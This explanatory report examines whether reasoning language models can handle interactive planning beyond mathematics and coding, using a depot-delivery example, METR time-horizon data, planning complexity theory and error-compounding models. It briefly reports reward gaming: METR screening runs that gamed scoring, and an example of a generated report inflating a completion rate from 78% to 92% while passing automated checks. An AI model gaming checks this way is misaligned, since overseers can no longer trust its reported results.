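# Can reasoning language models handle complex interactive planning beyond mathematics and coding?

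## What interactive planning is and what a reasoning model does

A language model is a program that predicts what comes next in a text. A reasoning model is a language model trained further, mostly on problems with checkable answers, to write a long stretch of intermediate text before it answers. OpenAI's o1 made the type widely known in 2024, and the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek followed with R1 in January 2025. These models have their strongest results in mathematics and programming. Researchers disagree about how far that skill carries over to planning, especially interactive planning, in which the model acts, observes the result and revises its plan, as a dispatcher or shopkeeper does.

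"Interactive planning" has a second meaning, which this report does not cover. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026), for example, it means that a person and a planning program settle goals and constraints in conversation.

### A planning problem, written down

The graduate textbook *Acting, Planning, and Learning* (Ghallab, Nau and Traverso, 2024) defines a planning domain as Σ = (S, A, γ, cost). S is the set of states the world can be in, and A is the set of actions. The transition function γ(s, a) gives the state that results from performing action a in state s. If γ(s, a) has no value, the action is not applicable, meaning it can't be performed in that state. Each action has a numerical cost, which can measure money, time or another quantity. A planning problem adds a starting state and a set of goal states.

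A plan is then a sequence of actions ⟨a₁, …, aₙ⟩. It solves the problem if every action is applicable in the state that the earlier ones produce and the last state is a goal state. It is optimal if no other solution has a lower total cost. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* that a run can reach its goal after an illegal step, and that a test of the end result alone would count it as a success.

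Suppose a depot has two vans and six parcels, one for each of the customers A to F. Each van holds three parcels. The roads, with driving times in minutes, are depot–A 10, A–B 10, B–C 10, C–depot 20, depot–D 15, D–E 10, E–F 15, F–depot 10, B–E 10 and E–C 15. Customer C is a clinic that accepts deliveries until minute 50. Loading and handing over parcels take no time.

A state records where each van is, where each parcel is, and the time. "Drive van 1 from B to C" is applicable only if van 1 is at B and the road is open. Its effect is to put the van at C and add ten minutes to the clock. Each parcel can be at the depot, in van 1, in van 2 or with its customer, and each van can be at any of seven places, so even this small example has 4⁶ × 7² = 200,704 combinations, not counting the time. Instead of listing them all, planning researchers describe states by a few variables and give each action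 preconditions and effects. The standard formal language for these descriptions is the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A classical planner is a search program that takes such a description and looks for a plan, without using a language model.

Here is a plan for the depot, and below it the plan that replaces it once something goes wrong. The numbers are arrival times.

| | Van 1 | Van 2 |
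|---|---|---|
| Plan at minute 0 | A 10, B 20, C 30, depot 50 | D 15, E 25, F 40, depot 50 |
| New plan at minute 20 | E 30 (drives through), C 45, depot 65 | unchanged |

The plan at minute 0 uses 100 van-minutes and reaches the clinic with twenty minutes to spare. Its horizon, the number of dependent steps between start and goal, is about ten for each van: three loadings, three handovers and four drives.

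### The road closes

At minute 20, after van 1 has served A and B, the road from B to C closes, so γ is now undefined for "drive van 1 from B to C". The textbook's simplest procedure for carrying out a plan checks each action before performing it, and here it stops and returns failure.

The dispatcher has to plan again from the current state. Van 1 could go back through A and the depot and reach the clinic from the other side, but it would arrive at minute 60, ten minutes too late. Going through E gets it there at minute 45 and back to the depot at minute 65. This route raises the total from 100 to 115 van-minutes, and every customer gets a parcel.

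The alternative to replanning is a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each state, so the driver at B already knows what to do if a road is closed. The survey *Large Language Models for Planning* (Cao, Men, et al., 2025) makes the same distinction between open-loop planning, which fixes the whole sequence of actions from the starting state, and closed-loop planning, which picks each action based on the states so far. Writing out a complete policy takes a lot of work. The depot has ten roads, each open or closed, which gives 1,024 road conditions. Together with the combinations above, that makes more than 200 million cases.

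Most working systems fall between the two. They plan some distance ahead, act, observe the result, and plan again. Nau (2025), in *Deterministic Representation and Acting*, a set of lectures based on the textbook, gives three options for replanning. The planner can make a new plan after every action, which suits unpredictable environments but takes time. It can keep the plan until a quick simulation of the remaining steps fails, though it may miss a better route that has opened up. Or it can repair the old plan, changing as little as possible, which makes sense once commitments have been made. For example, if E and F have already been told their delivery times, the dispatcher would rather not change van 2's plan.

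A language model that picks one action at a time acts as an implicit policy, and how good that policy is depends on how the model uses feedback. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026), a paper on evaluating such systems, counts revising the strategy within a session as adaptive, but not retrying the same call after an error. A system that keeps ordering van 1 down the closed road is interacting without planning interactively.

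Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues prove that interaction alone does not make a task harder when the task has a complete description and no surprises. A model that acts step by step can read the description, write the whole plan and then carry it out, so with enough steps allowed it can do at least as well as the same model planning in advance. If it does worse, the cause is how it acts. This result does not apply to the depot, because no description available at minute 0 mentions the closure.

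### What makes planning operational

Classical planning, as Ghallab and colleagues describe it, assumes that the world is finite and changes only when the planner acts, that every action has one predictable outcome, that the planner always knows the current state, and that there is no clock and no acting in parallel. Even two vans moving at once don't fit these assumptions well. The assumptions are still used because simple models are easier to build and search, and the resulting errors do little harm if they are rare and mild. In operational planning, such as dispatch, scheduling or stock control, the errors are often common and serious.

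Some of the state is hidden, which planning researchers call partial observability. The dispatcher cannot see whether the road from B to E is open, so they hold a belief, a probability for each possibility, and update it as news comes in. Suppose they believe the road is 80% likely to be open, and a driver's message from ten minutes ago reports moving traffic. If such messages arrive nine times in ten when the road is open and two times in ten when it has closed since, the belief becomes 0.8 × 0.9 / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2), or about 95%. A call to the road authority would establish whether the road is open, but it would take two of the five minutes van 1 has to spare. The call moves no parcel, but deciding whether it is worth two minutes is part of the planning. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (2026) distinguishes conservative planners, which commit only as far as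 verified facts reach, from aggressive ones, which plan all the way to the goal despite missing information.

Some actions cannot be undone. Suppose the driver turns back without asking and is at A by minute 30. From there the clinic is 30 minutes away through the depot and 35 through B and E, so the parcel will be late whatever anyone does next. Ghallab and colleagues call such a state a dead end, and note that dead ends are easy to detect when no action is left and hard to detect when many are. This one is hard to detect because the driver still has a working van and two open roads.

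Deadlines and shared resources link decisions that look separate. If van 1 is due to start another run at minute 60, the detour through E makes it five minutes late. Van 2 is back at minute 50 and could take that run, unless someone has promised it elsewhere. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PLANET*, a survey of planning tests, treat such constraints as a defining property of planning. A planner must also account for other agents, who have plans of their own. Everyone else heading for C also finds the road closed, and many will try the road through E, so the ten minutes on the map may become twenty. The clinic's receptionist might agree to stay until minute 60 if someone asks.

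### How a reasoning model learns, and what it writes

The training method is reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek started from an ordinary language model and gave it problems in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a program can check. A simple rule compared the model's final answer to a mathematics problem with the correct one, and test cases checked whether its code worked. DeepSeek also rewarded the model for putting its reasoning between markers and the answer after it.

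The model wrote 16 attempts at each question. The training procedure scored each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 are right and all keep to the format, a right attempt scores about +1.7 and a wrong one about −0.6. The procedure then made the model more likely to write text like the high-scoring attempts and less likely to write text like the low-scoring ones, with limits on how much one step could change it. Each step used 32 questions, or 512 attempts, and the first model in the series, R1-Zero, trained for 10,400 steps. The released R1 went through further stages, including training on worked examples of readable reasoning and on human preferences.

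If all 16 attempts fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam (2025) emphasize in *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?* that the method needs a model that already gets some answers right and a checker that can identify them.

The training produces extended reasoning, the intermediate text that the model writes before an answer or an action. Users can often set its length. During R1-Zero's training, it grew longer without anyone asking for that, and began to include checks, reconsidered steps and alternative approaches. Kambhampati and colleagues warn against reading this text as a record of thought, since the reward for correctness depended only on the final answer. They also examined models that had learned to imitate the written steps of a search algorithm. A significant share of the imitations were invalid, though an invalid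 one could still end in the right answer.

Before any van leaves the depot, a model can use this skill to write out both detours, add up the minutes and discard the one that arrives at minute 60. But it learned on problems that included all the information needed to solve them, and it can't find out whether the road to E is open by writing more text. It can also cross out a wrong line of algebra, whereas a wrong turn at B means the delivery fails.

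Training directly on work like the depot's is harder because there is no checker. *Reward Engine* (2026) describes a weekly report that gives a completion rate of 92% when the source data give 78%. The report passes a test of whether the file exists, and can pass a language model acting as judge. Even when the reward at the end is sound, it can be unclear which of a task's many steps deserves it. *Contrastive Reinforced Policy Optimization via Privileged Self-Distillation* (2026) lists this among the problems of applying the method to tool use, along with uncertainty after each action and compounding errors. At least one developer, in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), added records of tool use to the training data because reasoning practice alone was not enough.

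### Harnesses and tool calls

A language model only produces text, so to send a van anywhere it needs a harness, the software that feeds it observations, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. The harness gives the model a list of tools, such as "drive", "check road" and "phone customer". A tool call is text in an agreed format that names a tool and fills in the details, for example "drive, van 1, to E". The harness passes the order on and adds the outcome to the text that the model sees next. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a risk analysis, sums up the cycle as assess, act, observe, reassess.

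Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues sort tool calls into those that inspect the world and those that change it. In their tests, a call with a misspelt name only returns an error message, but an inapplicable action ends the run because, they reason, it might be unsafe or illegal in real use. Other harnesses are less strict, and the same model can score differently on different harnesses.

Better reasoning does not solve every problem in interactive planning. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points to a tool's permissions, the accuracy of its output, and the side effects of using it. If the traffic feed is an hour old, a model that reasons flawlessly at B can still send the van down a closed road.

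### Three meanings of "can handle"

People who say that a reasoning model can, or cannot, handle planning may mean any of three things.

Someone who says a model can handle planning may mean that it succeeds with some setup, whatever the setup includes. In that sense, a model that translates the dispatcher's problem into PDDL and passes it to a classical planner has handled the depot problem, although the planner did the searching. Kambhampati and colleagues favour similar arrangements, in which the model proposes plans and a sound checker rejects any that fail. A firm that wants its parcels delivered may care only that the setup works.

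The claim may be that the model succeeds by its own reasoning. The harness relays observations and carries out the model's orders, and no other program searches for a plan or checks one. This is the claim that matters for whether skill in mathematics carries over to interactive planning. A model that writes and runs its own route-finding program is a borderline case, because code does the search but the model wrote the code.

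Or they may mean that it succeeds reliably, quickly enough and at an acceptable cost. A dispatcher with a 95% chance of getting each day right has about a 36% chance of getting through a month of twenty working days without a mistake. Vendors charge for the intermediate text, and Kambhampati and colleagues observe that a specialised solver may be cheaper. Delay can also make a correct plan fail. Van 1 has five minutes to spare at B, so if the model reasons for six minutes before correctly choosing the road through E, the van will reach the clinic after it shuts.

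Evidence for one of these claims may not settle the others. A model may run the depot well with a solver and badly without one, or find the right detour on most days and still be a poor choice for the job. The question is therefore which kinds of interactive planning reasoning models succeed at, in which of the three senses, and how much of their success or failure comes from extended reasoning rather than the surrounding software.

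## What has been shown in mathematics and programming

Reasoning models have their best results in the two fields that supply most of their training problems, and by late 2026 those results included answers to famous open questions. By August OpenAI had published results on long-standing problems in geometry, cryptography and complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem needs. In October its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The result implies two other central conjectures of analysis, Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture, in every dimension. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), the models had the proof on 18 October, and a day later there was also a version in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. In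 November the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how evenly the prime numbers are spread, was also proved with AI.

A proof fits the textbook definition of a plan. The state is the set of statements established so far, an action applies a rule of inference, and the goal is any state that contains the theorem. Reasoning models that can prove theorems can therefore do at least some planning. But planning is easier in mathematics because statements stay proved, so a useless step wastes effort but never puts the theorem out of reach. All the rules are also known, and nothing changes while the model is reasoning.

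### Programming, measured in human hours

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress in programming by the length of task a model can finish. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length, in working time for a human expert, at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. This horizon measures difficulty. Unlike the horizon of the depot plan, it does not count dependent steps. It also does not measure how long a model can work unattended, and models usually finish a task several times faster than people do.

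To get the human times, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts. Each model then makes six runs at each task inside a harness. Reviewers look for runs that gamed the scoring, and METR fits a curve to the results. In simple form the curve is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1 and h is four hours, the model should complete 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR chose ones that a newcomer can understand from the instructions and a program can score.

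METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for an early GPT-4 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025. Since 2023, the longest horizon had doubled about every 131 days. The testing software also affected the results a little. On the same tasks, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in METR's old software and 78 minutes in the new.

By then, few of METR's tasks were still hard enough to test the models. Only 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just 5 of those and estimated the rest. When a model succeeds at nearly every task, the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50% has to be extrapolated beyond the data. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, a horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to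 66 hours. Since May 2026, METR has warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November 2026, presents METR's new set of evaluations, which has much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling every 3.6 months. Most of the human completion times in the new set are estimates.

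Models did worse on open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design new evaluations for its own researchers, and the staff found none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal adds that Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, whereas every model a year earlier had been clearly below it. With so few tasks of this kind, it is hard to say how fast models will improve on them.

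Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data and found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for a model. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times. The doubling times changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the growth rate is more certain than any single horizon.

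### What researchers hand to their agents

METR's tasks are tidy by design, but OpenAI has data on the less tidy work its researchers give coding agents every day. The November report in OpenAI's series *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the agents finish this work without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the estimated rate for assignments that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For four- to eight-hour assignments, it rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautions that part of the rise may come from changes in what researchers delegate.

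The type of task made a bigger difference to success rates than those seven months did. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of assignments to monitor training runs for problems, but only 25% of assignments to write the code that runs finished models and serves their answers.

People still did much of the planning. In the September report of the same series, OpenAI found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text the agents produced, though this is weak evidence because a plan takes far fewer words than the code that carries it out. OpenAI also reports that people set the research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

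Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasts based on METR's chart badly overstate what agents can do in real research. Faisal reports Naam's estimate that agents reach 80% success on real tasks that take humans about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Naam discusses the objection that some of the real tasks may be impossible, which would shorten the horizon of any agent or person. This could affect the size of the gap, but its direction is much less in doubt, because METR itself found that agents do worse on messier tasks and score substantially lower when people judge the whole piece of work than when an automatic test does.

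### What the depot lacks

Mathematics and programming have four advantages in common, and the depot with its two vans has each of them only in part.

Proofs and programs can be checked easily and exactly. Lean accepts a proof or rejects it, and a test suite does much the same for a program. Reinforcement learning depends on such checks, and Newsroom America notes that it is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. At the depot, a short program can add up the minutes of any proposed route if the map is right, but it cannot check whether the roads are open. By evening everyone knows whether the clinic got its parcel, which is an exact check, but it comes after the decision.

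Retries carry almost no penalty. If a model has a 5% chance of proving a theorem, and its attempts are independent, 60 attempts give it a 95% chance of at least one success, and Lean will identify the proof that works. In practice, attempts are not independent. METR looked at a GPT-5 agent on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying mainly helps with the tasks that had mixed results. The dispatcher can try out routes on paper for the five minutes that van 1 can wait, but once the van has turned back towards A, it has used its only attempt.

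Problem statements in mathematics and programming are complete. A conjecture, for instance, contains everything a solver needs to know about what to prove. METR makes its tasks self-contained so that they are fair to both people and models, but notes that most real work draws on earlier conversations and tacit knowledge. In the depot example, the data at minute 0 don't include the road closure or the receptionist's goodwill.

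Models also have a great deal of mathematical text and code to learn from. *From Atomic to Agentic* (Kuang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 150 existing sets of mathematics problems and drew on 27 of them for a new test. Public code is plentiful, and much of it comes with tests and a record of changes. Textbooks cover vehicle routing in the abstract, but few dispatchers write down why they chose a route and what happened next.

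### Programming agents already plan interactively

Of these advantages, a full problem statement is the one programming agents are least sure to have, because the state of a large program is partly hidden. An agent reads some files, edits one, runs the tests, reads the errors and revises. METR describes the typical long task as debugging a complex system in which "each fix reveals new problems" that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. This is interactive planning under partial observability, since the agent must act to find out where the fault lies.

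"Interactive" and "beyond coding" are therefore two different boundaries, and a task can lie across one without lying across the other.

| | Whole plan written in advance | Model acts, observes and revises |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and code | a proof, a short program | debugging a large system |
| Other planning | the depot's plan at minute 0 | the road closure at minute 20 |

Success at debugging shows that acting in steps is not an obstacle in itself, which fits the proof by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues that interaction alone does not make a fully described task harder. Actions in the road closure are harder to undo than in programming, where a programmer can restore yesterday's version of a file. Code also stays the same while the model reasons, and it doesn't act on plans of its own.

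Monitoring a training run is more like dispatch than debugging is, because the run continues while the agent watches. The 79% success rate on monitoring is somewhat encouraging. But the run happens inside a computer, so logs can record far more about it than a dispatcher learns about the roads.

### Correct answers, weaker steps

Kuang and colleagues built AgenticMathBench to test whether models that get the right answers in mathematics are also good at the parts of the work an agent must do. They had an agent solve problems in explicit steps, kept 17.3% of the solutions after filtering, and made several tasks from them. In one, the model writes a whole plan, and a strong language model compares it with a reference plan. In another, the model sees a solution cut off after 20%, 50% or 80% of its steps and must say what comes next. In a third, the model judges whether a solution is correct.

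The table compares some of the results with scores on the 2025 AIME, an American school competition graded only on final answers. All figures are percentages.

| Model | AIME 2025 | Whole plan | Next step | Judging correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.0 | 85.1 | 41.0 | 49.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.7 | 66.2 | 34.2 | 52.8 |
| GLM-4.7 | 95.7 | 8.3 | 29.0 | 47.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.9 | 44.3 | 46.1 | 44.4 |

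Kuang and colleagues conclude that many models can reason about a plan offline but struggle to plan as they go, and that training aimed at mathematical answers may reduce interactive skill. In one of their examples, the model has an equation in factored form and should work through the factors next, but several models multiplied the factors out again or jumped straight to an answer.

On the feedback tasks, GPT-5.2 did no better on correctness than the 50% expected from random guessing. No model scored above 35% at suggesting repairs for faulty solutions, although the best ones could often explain why a repair was necessary.

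There are reasons to discount some of these results. The next-step score measures agreement with one reference solution, so a different but valid step loses marks, and a strong model that skips ahead may already have done the intermediate work. Maverick beats GPT-5.2 on this score but is unlikely to be the better planner. GLM-4.7's score of 8.3 is also suspicious. Only 4.4% of its Lean statements compiled, against 99.6% for the much smaller Qwen3-32B, which looks more like an output format problem than a lack of skill. The whole-plan and next-step tasks are scored differently, so the fall from 85.1 to 41.0 does not measure lost ability. The study also compares different models rather than one model before and after mathematical training, so it cannot show that the training caused the trade-off.

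Still, a final-answer score is weak evidence of how well a model takes over a half-finished job or spots a mistake in it, and the dispatcher at minute 20 has to do both.

### From mathematics and code to planning in general

The case for expecting reasoning models to handle operational planning can be set out in steps.

1. Reasoning models solve very hard mathematical problems and finish long programming tasks.
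2. Both kinds of work require planning, and long programming tasks require interactive planning.
3. The models therefore have a planning skill that is not tied to a single subject.
4. That skill still works when a task lacks exact checking in advance, free retries, a full statement and a large stock of worked examples.
5. So reasoning models can handle planning in general, including operational planning.

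The first premise is well established, and the second follows from what planning means. The third is plausible, though a model with extensive practice in two fields might have learned a separate skill for each. The fourth is untested. Proofs and METR's standard tasks come with most of the four advantages, so proving more theorems would not add evidence for the fourth premise.

The models did poorly on METR's open-ended tasks, which can't be checked exactly. These results are only modest evidence against the fourth premise, because designing a useful evaluation requires research taste that choosing between two detours doesn't.

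People who think reasoning skills transfer beyond mathematics and programming can say that the advantages of those fields, such as checkable answers, matter mainly during training. A person may learn to reason from puzzles with known answers and later reason well about questions without them. Those who doubt this can reply that much of the skill is trying, testing and discarding ideas, and that without a test the model can't tell good ideas from bad ones. Experiments that train a model on one kind of task and test it on another provide direct evidence on this disagreement.

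Someone who only needs the model to succeed with some setup can try to avoid relying on the fourth premise. They could build a simulator of the depot, let the model test and discard routes there, and use the best one. The plan would then depend on the simulator matching the roads. At minute 20, the simulator would still show the closed road as open unless someone had updated it.

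## What theory predicts about long plans

Even with a perfect simulator of the depot, a model would still have to find a good plan. Complexity theory describes how much searching this can take for any planner. Separate arguments concern how likely a language model is to get through many steps without a mistake.

### Any plan or the best plan

Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, studied a very simple form of classical planning, where a state is a list of conditions that are true or false. Even in this form, deciding whether any plan exists is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems in PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes.

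With n true-or-false conditions there are 2ⁿ states, so a plan that never repeats a state can have up to 2ⁿ − 1 actions. Such a plan may be too long to write down, but a program can test whether one exists without writing it out. The program tries each state as a possible midpoint and checks the two halves in the same way, reusing the same memory for each half. After n halvings only single actions are left, so the program only needs to store about n states at once, though it may run for a very long time.

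The problem is as hard as any in PSPACE because a planning problem can simulate a computer. The conditions record what is in each memory cell, each action carries out one step of a program, and the goal is reached when the program answers yes. A fast general planner could therefore quickly find the answer of any program that uses limited memory. Lecture slides from the University of Basel give the usual conclusion that no polynomial-time method solves all planning problems unless P = PSPACE, which few researchers believe.

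This result applies to reasoning models, since writing a polynomially long text takes polynomial time. But it applies to classical planners and human dispatchers too, so it gives no reason to think language models are especially bad at planning. It is also a worst-case result, and many practical domains are much easier.

*New Complexity Results for Classical Planning Benchmarks* (Helmert, 2006) analyzes the domains of two international planning competitions. In five of them, which deal with depots, drivers, air travel, satellites and planetary rovers, finding a valid plan is easy because a planner can achieve one goal at a time. Finding a plan with the fewest actions is NP-hard in all five. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check, and no known method solves them all quickly. Airport ground traffic is harder because aircraft block one another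 on the taxiways. Even deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete in that domain, and some shortest plans are exponentially long.

Blocksworld, the best-known planning puzzle, shows the difference between finding any plan and finding the best one. Blocks stand in stacks on a table, a move takes one uncovered block to the table or onto another uncovered block, and the goal is a new set of stacks. Gupta and Nau (1992), in *On the complexity of blocks-world planning*, point out that a planner can always reach the goal by putting every block on the table and then building the goal stacks from the bottom up, which takes at most two moves per block.

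Suppose block 1 is on block 2, block 2 is on block 3, and block 4 is on block 5. The goal is to put 1 on 5, 5 on 2, and 4 on 3. The recipe takes six moves.

| | Moves |
|---|---|
| Table first | 1 to table, 2 to table, 4 to table, 5 onto 2, 1 onto 5, 4 onto 3 |
| Shortest | 1 to table, 2 to table, 4 onto 3, 5 onto 2, 1 onto 5 |

Blocks 1 and 4 are in each other's way because 1 sits above the place where 4 must go, and 4 sits on the block that 1 must go on. Gupta and Nau call this a deadlock. Moving 1 aside resolves it, and 4 can then go straight to its place. With many overlapping deadlocks, choosing the smallest set of blocks to move aside is NP-hard. A plan at most twice as long as the shortest is still quick to find.

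So a plan's length is a poor measure of how hard it was to find. A thousand-step Blocksworld plan made with the recipe requires careful tracking of the blocks but very few choices. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) found that models often use this recipe.

Operational planning tends to fall on the harder side of this gap, because a deadline rules out plans that are valid but slow. There are 720 ways to assign the depot's six parcels to vans and order the deliveries, and a computer can try them all. With 60 parcels and 20 vans, there are about 10⁸² ways, which is too many to try.

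### When part of the world is hidden

A planner that can't see the whole state has to consider every state it might be in. With n true-or-false conditions, there are 2ⁿ possible states and 2^(2ⁿ) possible sets of states. For example, a dispatcher who has heard nothing about a depot's ten roads has to consider all 1,024 combinations of open and closed roads, and each piece of news rules some out. The number of different sets of combinations that could remain is 2^1,024, which has 309 digits.

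*Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability* (Rintanen, 2004) completed the complexity classification for plans that must be certain to reach the goal. For these plans, the planner needs to know which states are possible but not how probable they are.

| What the planner faces | What a plan looks like | Complexity of deciding whether one exists |
|---|---|---|
| Known start, predictable actions | a sequence | PSPACE |
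| Unpredictable actions, state always visible | branches for each outcome | exponential time |
| Uncertain state, no observations | one sequence that works from every possible state | exponential memory |
| Unpredictable actions, some observations | branches for each observation | doubly exponential time |

Planning can become even harder when probabilities are involved. If a plan must have, say, a 90% chance of success and the planner can observe nothing, no program can always decide whether such a plan exists. Rintanen notes that the same is true when the planner can observe part of the state.

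These are also worst cases, and acting step by step avoids much of the work. At minute 20 the dispatcher needs to know about only two roads, B–E and E–C, which have four possible combinations. The dispatcher can phone about those two instead of preparing for all 1,024 combinations, but must first work out which roads matter.

### How errors add up

A common argument that language models will struggle with long plans assumes that a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and that one wrong step ruins the plan. A plan of n steps then succeeds with probability pⁿ. At p = 0.99, a 100-step plan succeeds about 37% of the time. The chance of success falls to one half at roughly 0.69/(1 − p) steps, which is 69 steps in this case.

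But a model may notice its mistakes. Suppose it detects and repairs each one with probability r before it does any harm. A step then goes wrong for good only if the model makes an error, with probability 1 − p, and fails to repair it, with probability 1 − r. The chance of success becomes

P = (1 − (1 − p)(1 − r))ⁿ

With r = 0.9, the permanent error rate falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000.

| Steps | p = 0.99, no repair | p = 0.99, r = 0.9 |
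|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.37 |

In theory, catching nine in ten errors lets a model complete plans as long as it could if it made a tenth as many errors. Success still becomes less likely as plans get longer, but how quickly depends on the model's error rate and the share of errors it catches, which theory alone doesn't determine.

Both assumptions can fail. Errors are often not independent, because a model that misreads the map will make many bad moves, and one that reads it correctly may make none. Suppose a model never errs on half of its tasks and gets 98% of steps right on the other half. Its average is still 99% per step, but it completes 57% of 100-step tasks, not the 37% expected if errors were independent. METR's GPT-5 agent, which always succeeded on some tasks and always failed on others, looks more like this mixture. The completion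 rate can also be lower than independence predicts, if each error makes the next more likely or if accuracy drops as the text gets longer.

Repair fails when an action is irreversible. A model that realises at minute 30 that van 1 should not have turned back can do nothing about it. If 20 of 100 steps are irreversible and r = 0.9 for the rest, the chance of success is 0.99²⁰ × 0.999⁸⁰, or about 0.76, compared with 0.90 if no steps were irreversible. The formula also ignores the time that repair takes, and the clinic closes too soon for repairs. A model that checks its own work may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the mistake, so r can be lowest for the errors that matter most.

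### A claimed limit of 19 to 31 steps

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the network's design causes accuracy per step to fall as the reasoning gets longer. Most language models are transformers. To produce each new piece of text, a transformer assigns weights to the earlier pieces, an operation called attention. The weights add up to one, so they spread more thinly as the text grows, and the paper argues that this makes it harder for the model to pick out the current state. According to the paper, the limit is how much information the model can retrieve at each step, not the total amount attention can hold.

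The paper's bound on the chance of d steps without any error is

P ≤ exp(−ε₀d − γd²/(2L))

where ε₀ is a basic error rate, γ sets how fast errors grow, and L is the length over which the model loses track. The values given for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, are 0.02, 0.15 and 150. The error rate then starts at about 2% and doubles by step 20. The bound reaches 50% at about 22 steps. Without the squared term it would do so at about 35.

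The main experiment used puzzles in which a model reorders a row of items by swapping neighbours. On puzzles that needed more than 20 swaps, twelve models solved 17–42% by reasoning alone and 76–94% with access to an exact search program. Without the program, accuracy fell below 50% at 19 to 31 steps, depending on the model. Asking for longer reasoning raised accuracy by about one percentage point. Training a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on 5,000 ideal solutions also raised its accuracy by about one point, which the paper interprets as a sign of an architectural ceiling.

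The comparison with tools is weaker evidence than it seems, because the search program solved the puzzle exactly and the model only had to pass it the puzzle and copy the answer back correctly. According to the paper, this gives an upper bound on the benefit of tools. The result is good evidence for delegating a problem when an exact solver exists, but the depot has no exact solver to predict whether the receptionist will wait.

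The evidence for a ceiling is weaker. The fitted curve uses parameters estimated from the same data, and the training experiment covers one small model. The predicted relation between network size and horizon rests on four models, none of them a reasoning model. The reasoning models ran at medium effort, so their horizons are lower bounds. o3-mini reached 31 steps, more than the larger o3, and the paper suggests that its way of reasoning extended its horizon. If so, a fixed limit set by the network can't be the whole explanation. The bound also applies only to error-free reasoning, but the experiment counted correct final answers, which a model can reach even if it makes mistakes and corrects them.

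Frontier models have also gone far past 31 steps. Corrêa and colleagues collected valid plans of more than 200 steps from models without tools, including one of 1,729 steps from GPT-5. With the values for GPT-4o, the bound puts the chance of 200 steps without an error at about 4 in 100 billion. To have an even chance of completing 1,729 steps, a model could average only about one unrepaired error per 2,500 steps.

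These plans don't show that accuracy stays level as plans grow, since the models failed on many other tasks. GPT-5's longest plan operates a lift, a repetitive task with little to remember at each step. Still, the plans are exact and checkable, like the tasks the paper's limit is meant to cover. The range of 19 to 31 steps therefore describes particular models, tasks and settings, and isn't a general limit on transformers. The practical advice to have software check any exact calculation that matters still holds.

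### Can a transformer check a plan?

The repair rate r depends on whether a model can recognise a bad plan. A transformer that has learned to check short plans may not check longer ones correctly. Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* that this depends on how actions change the world.

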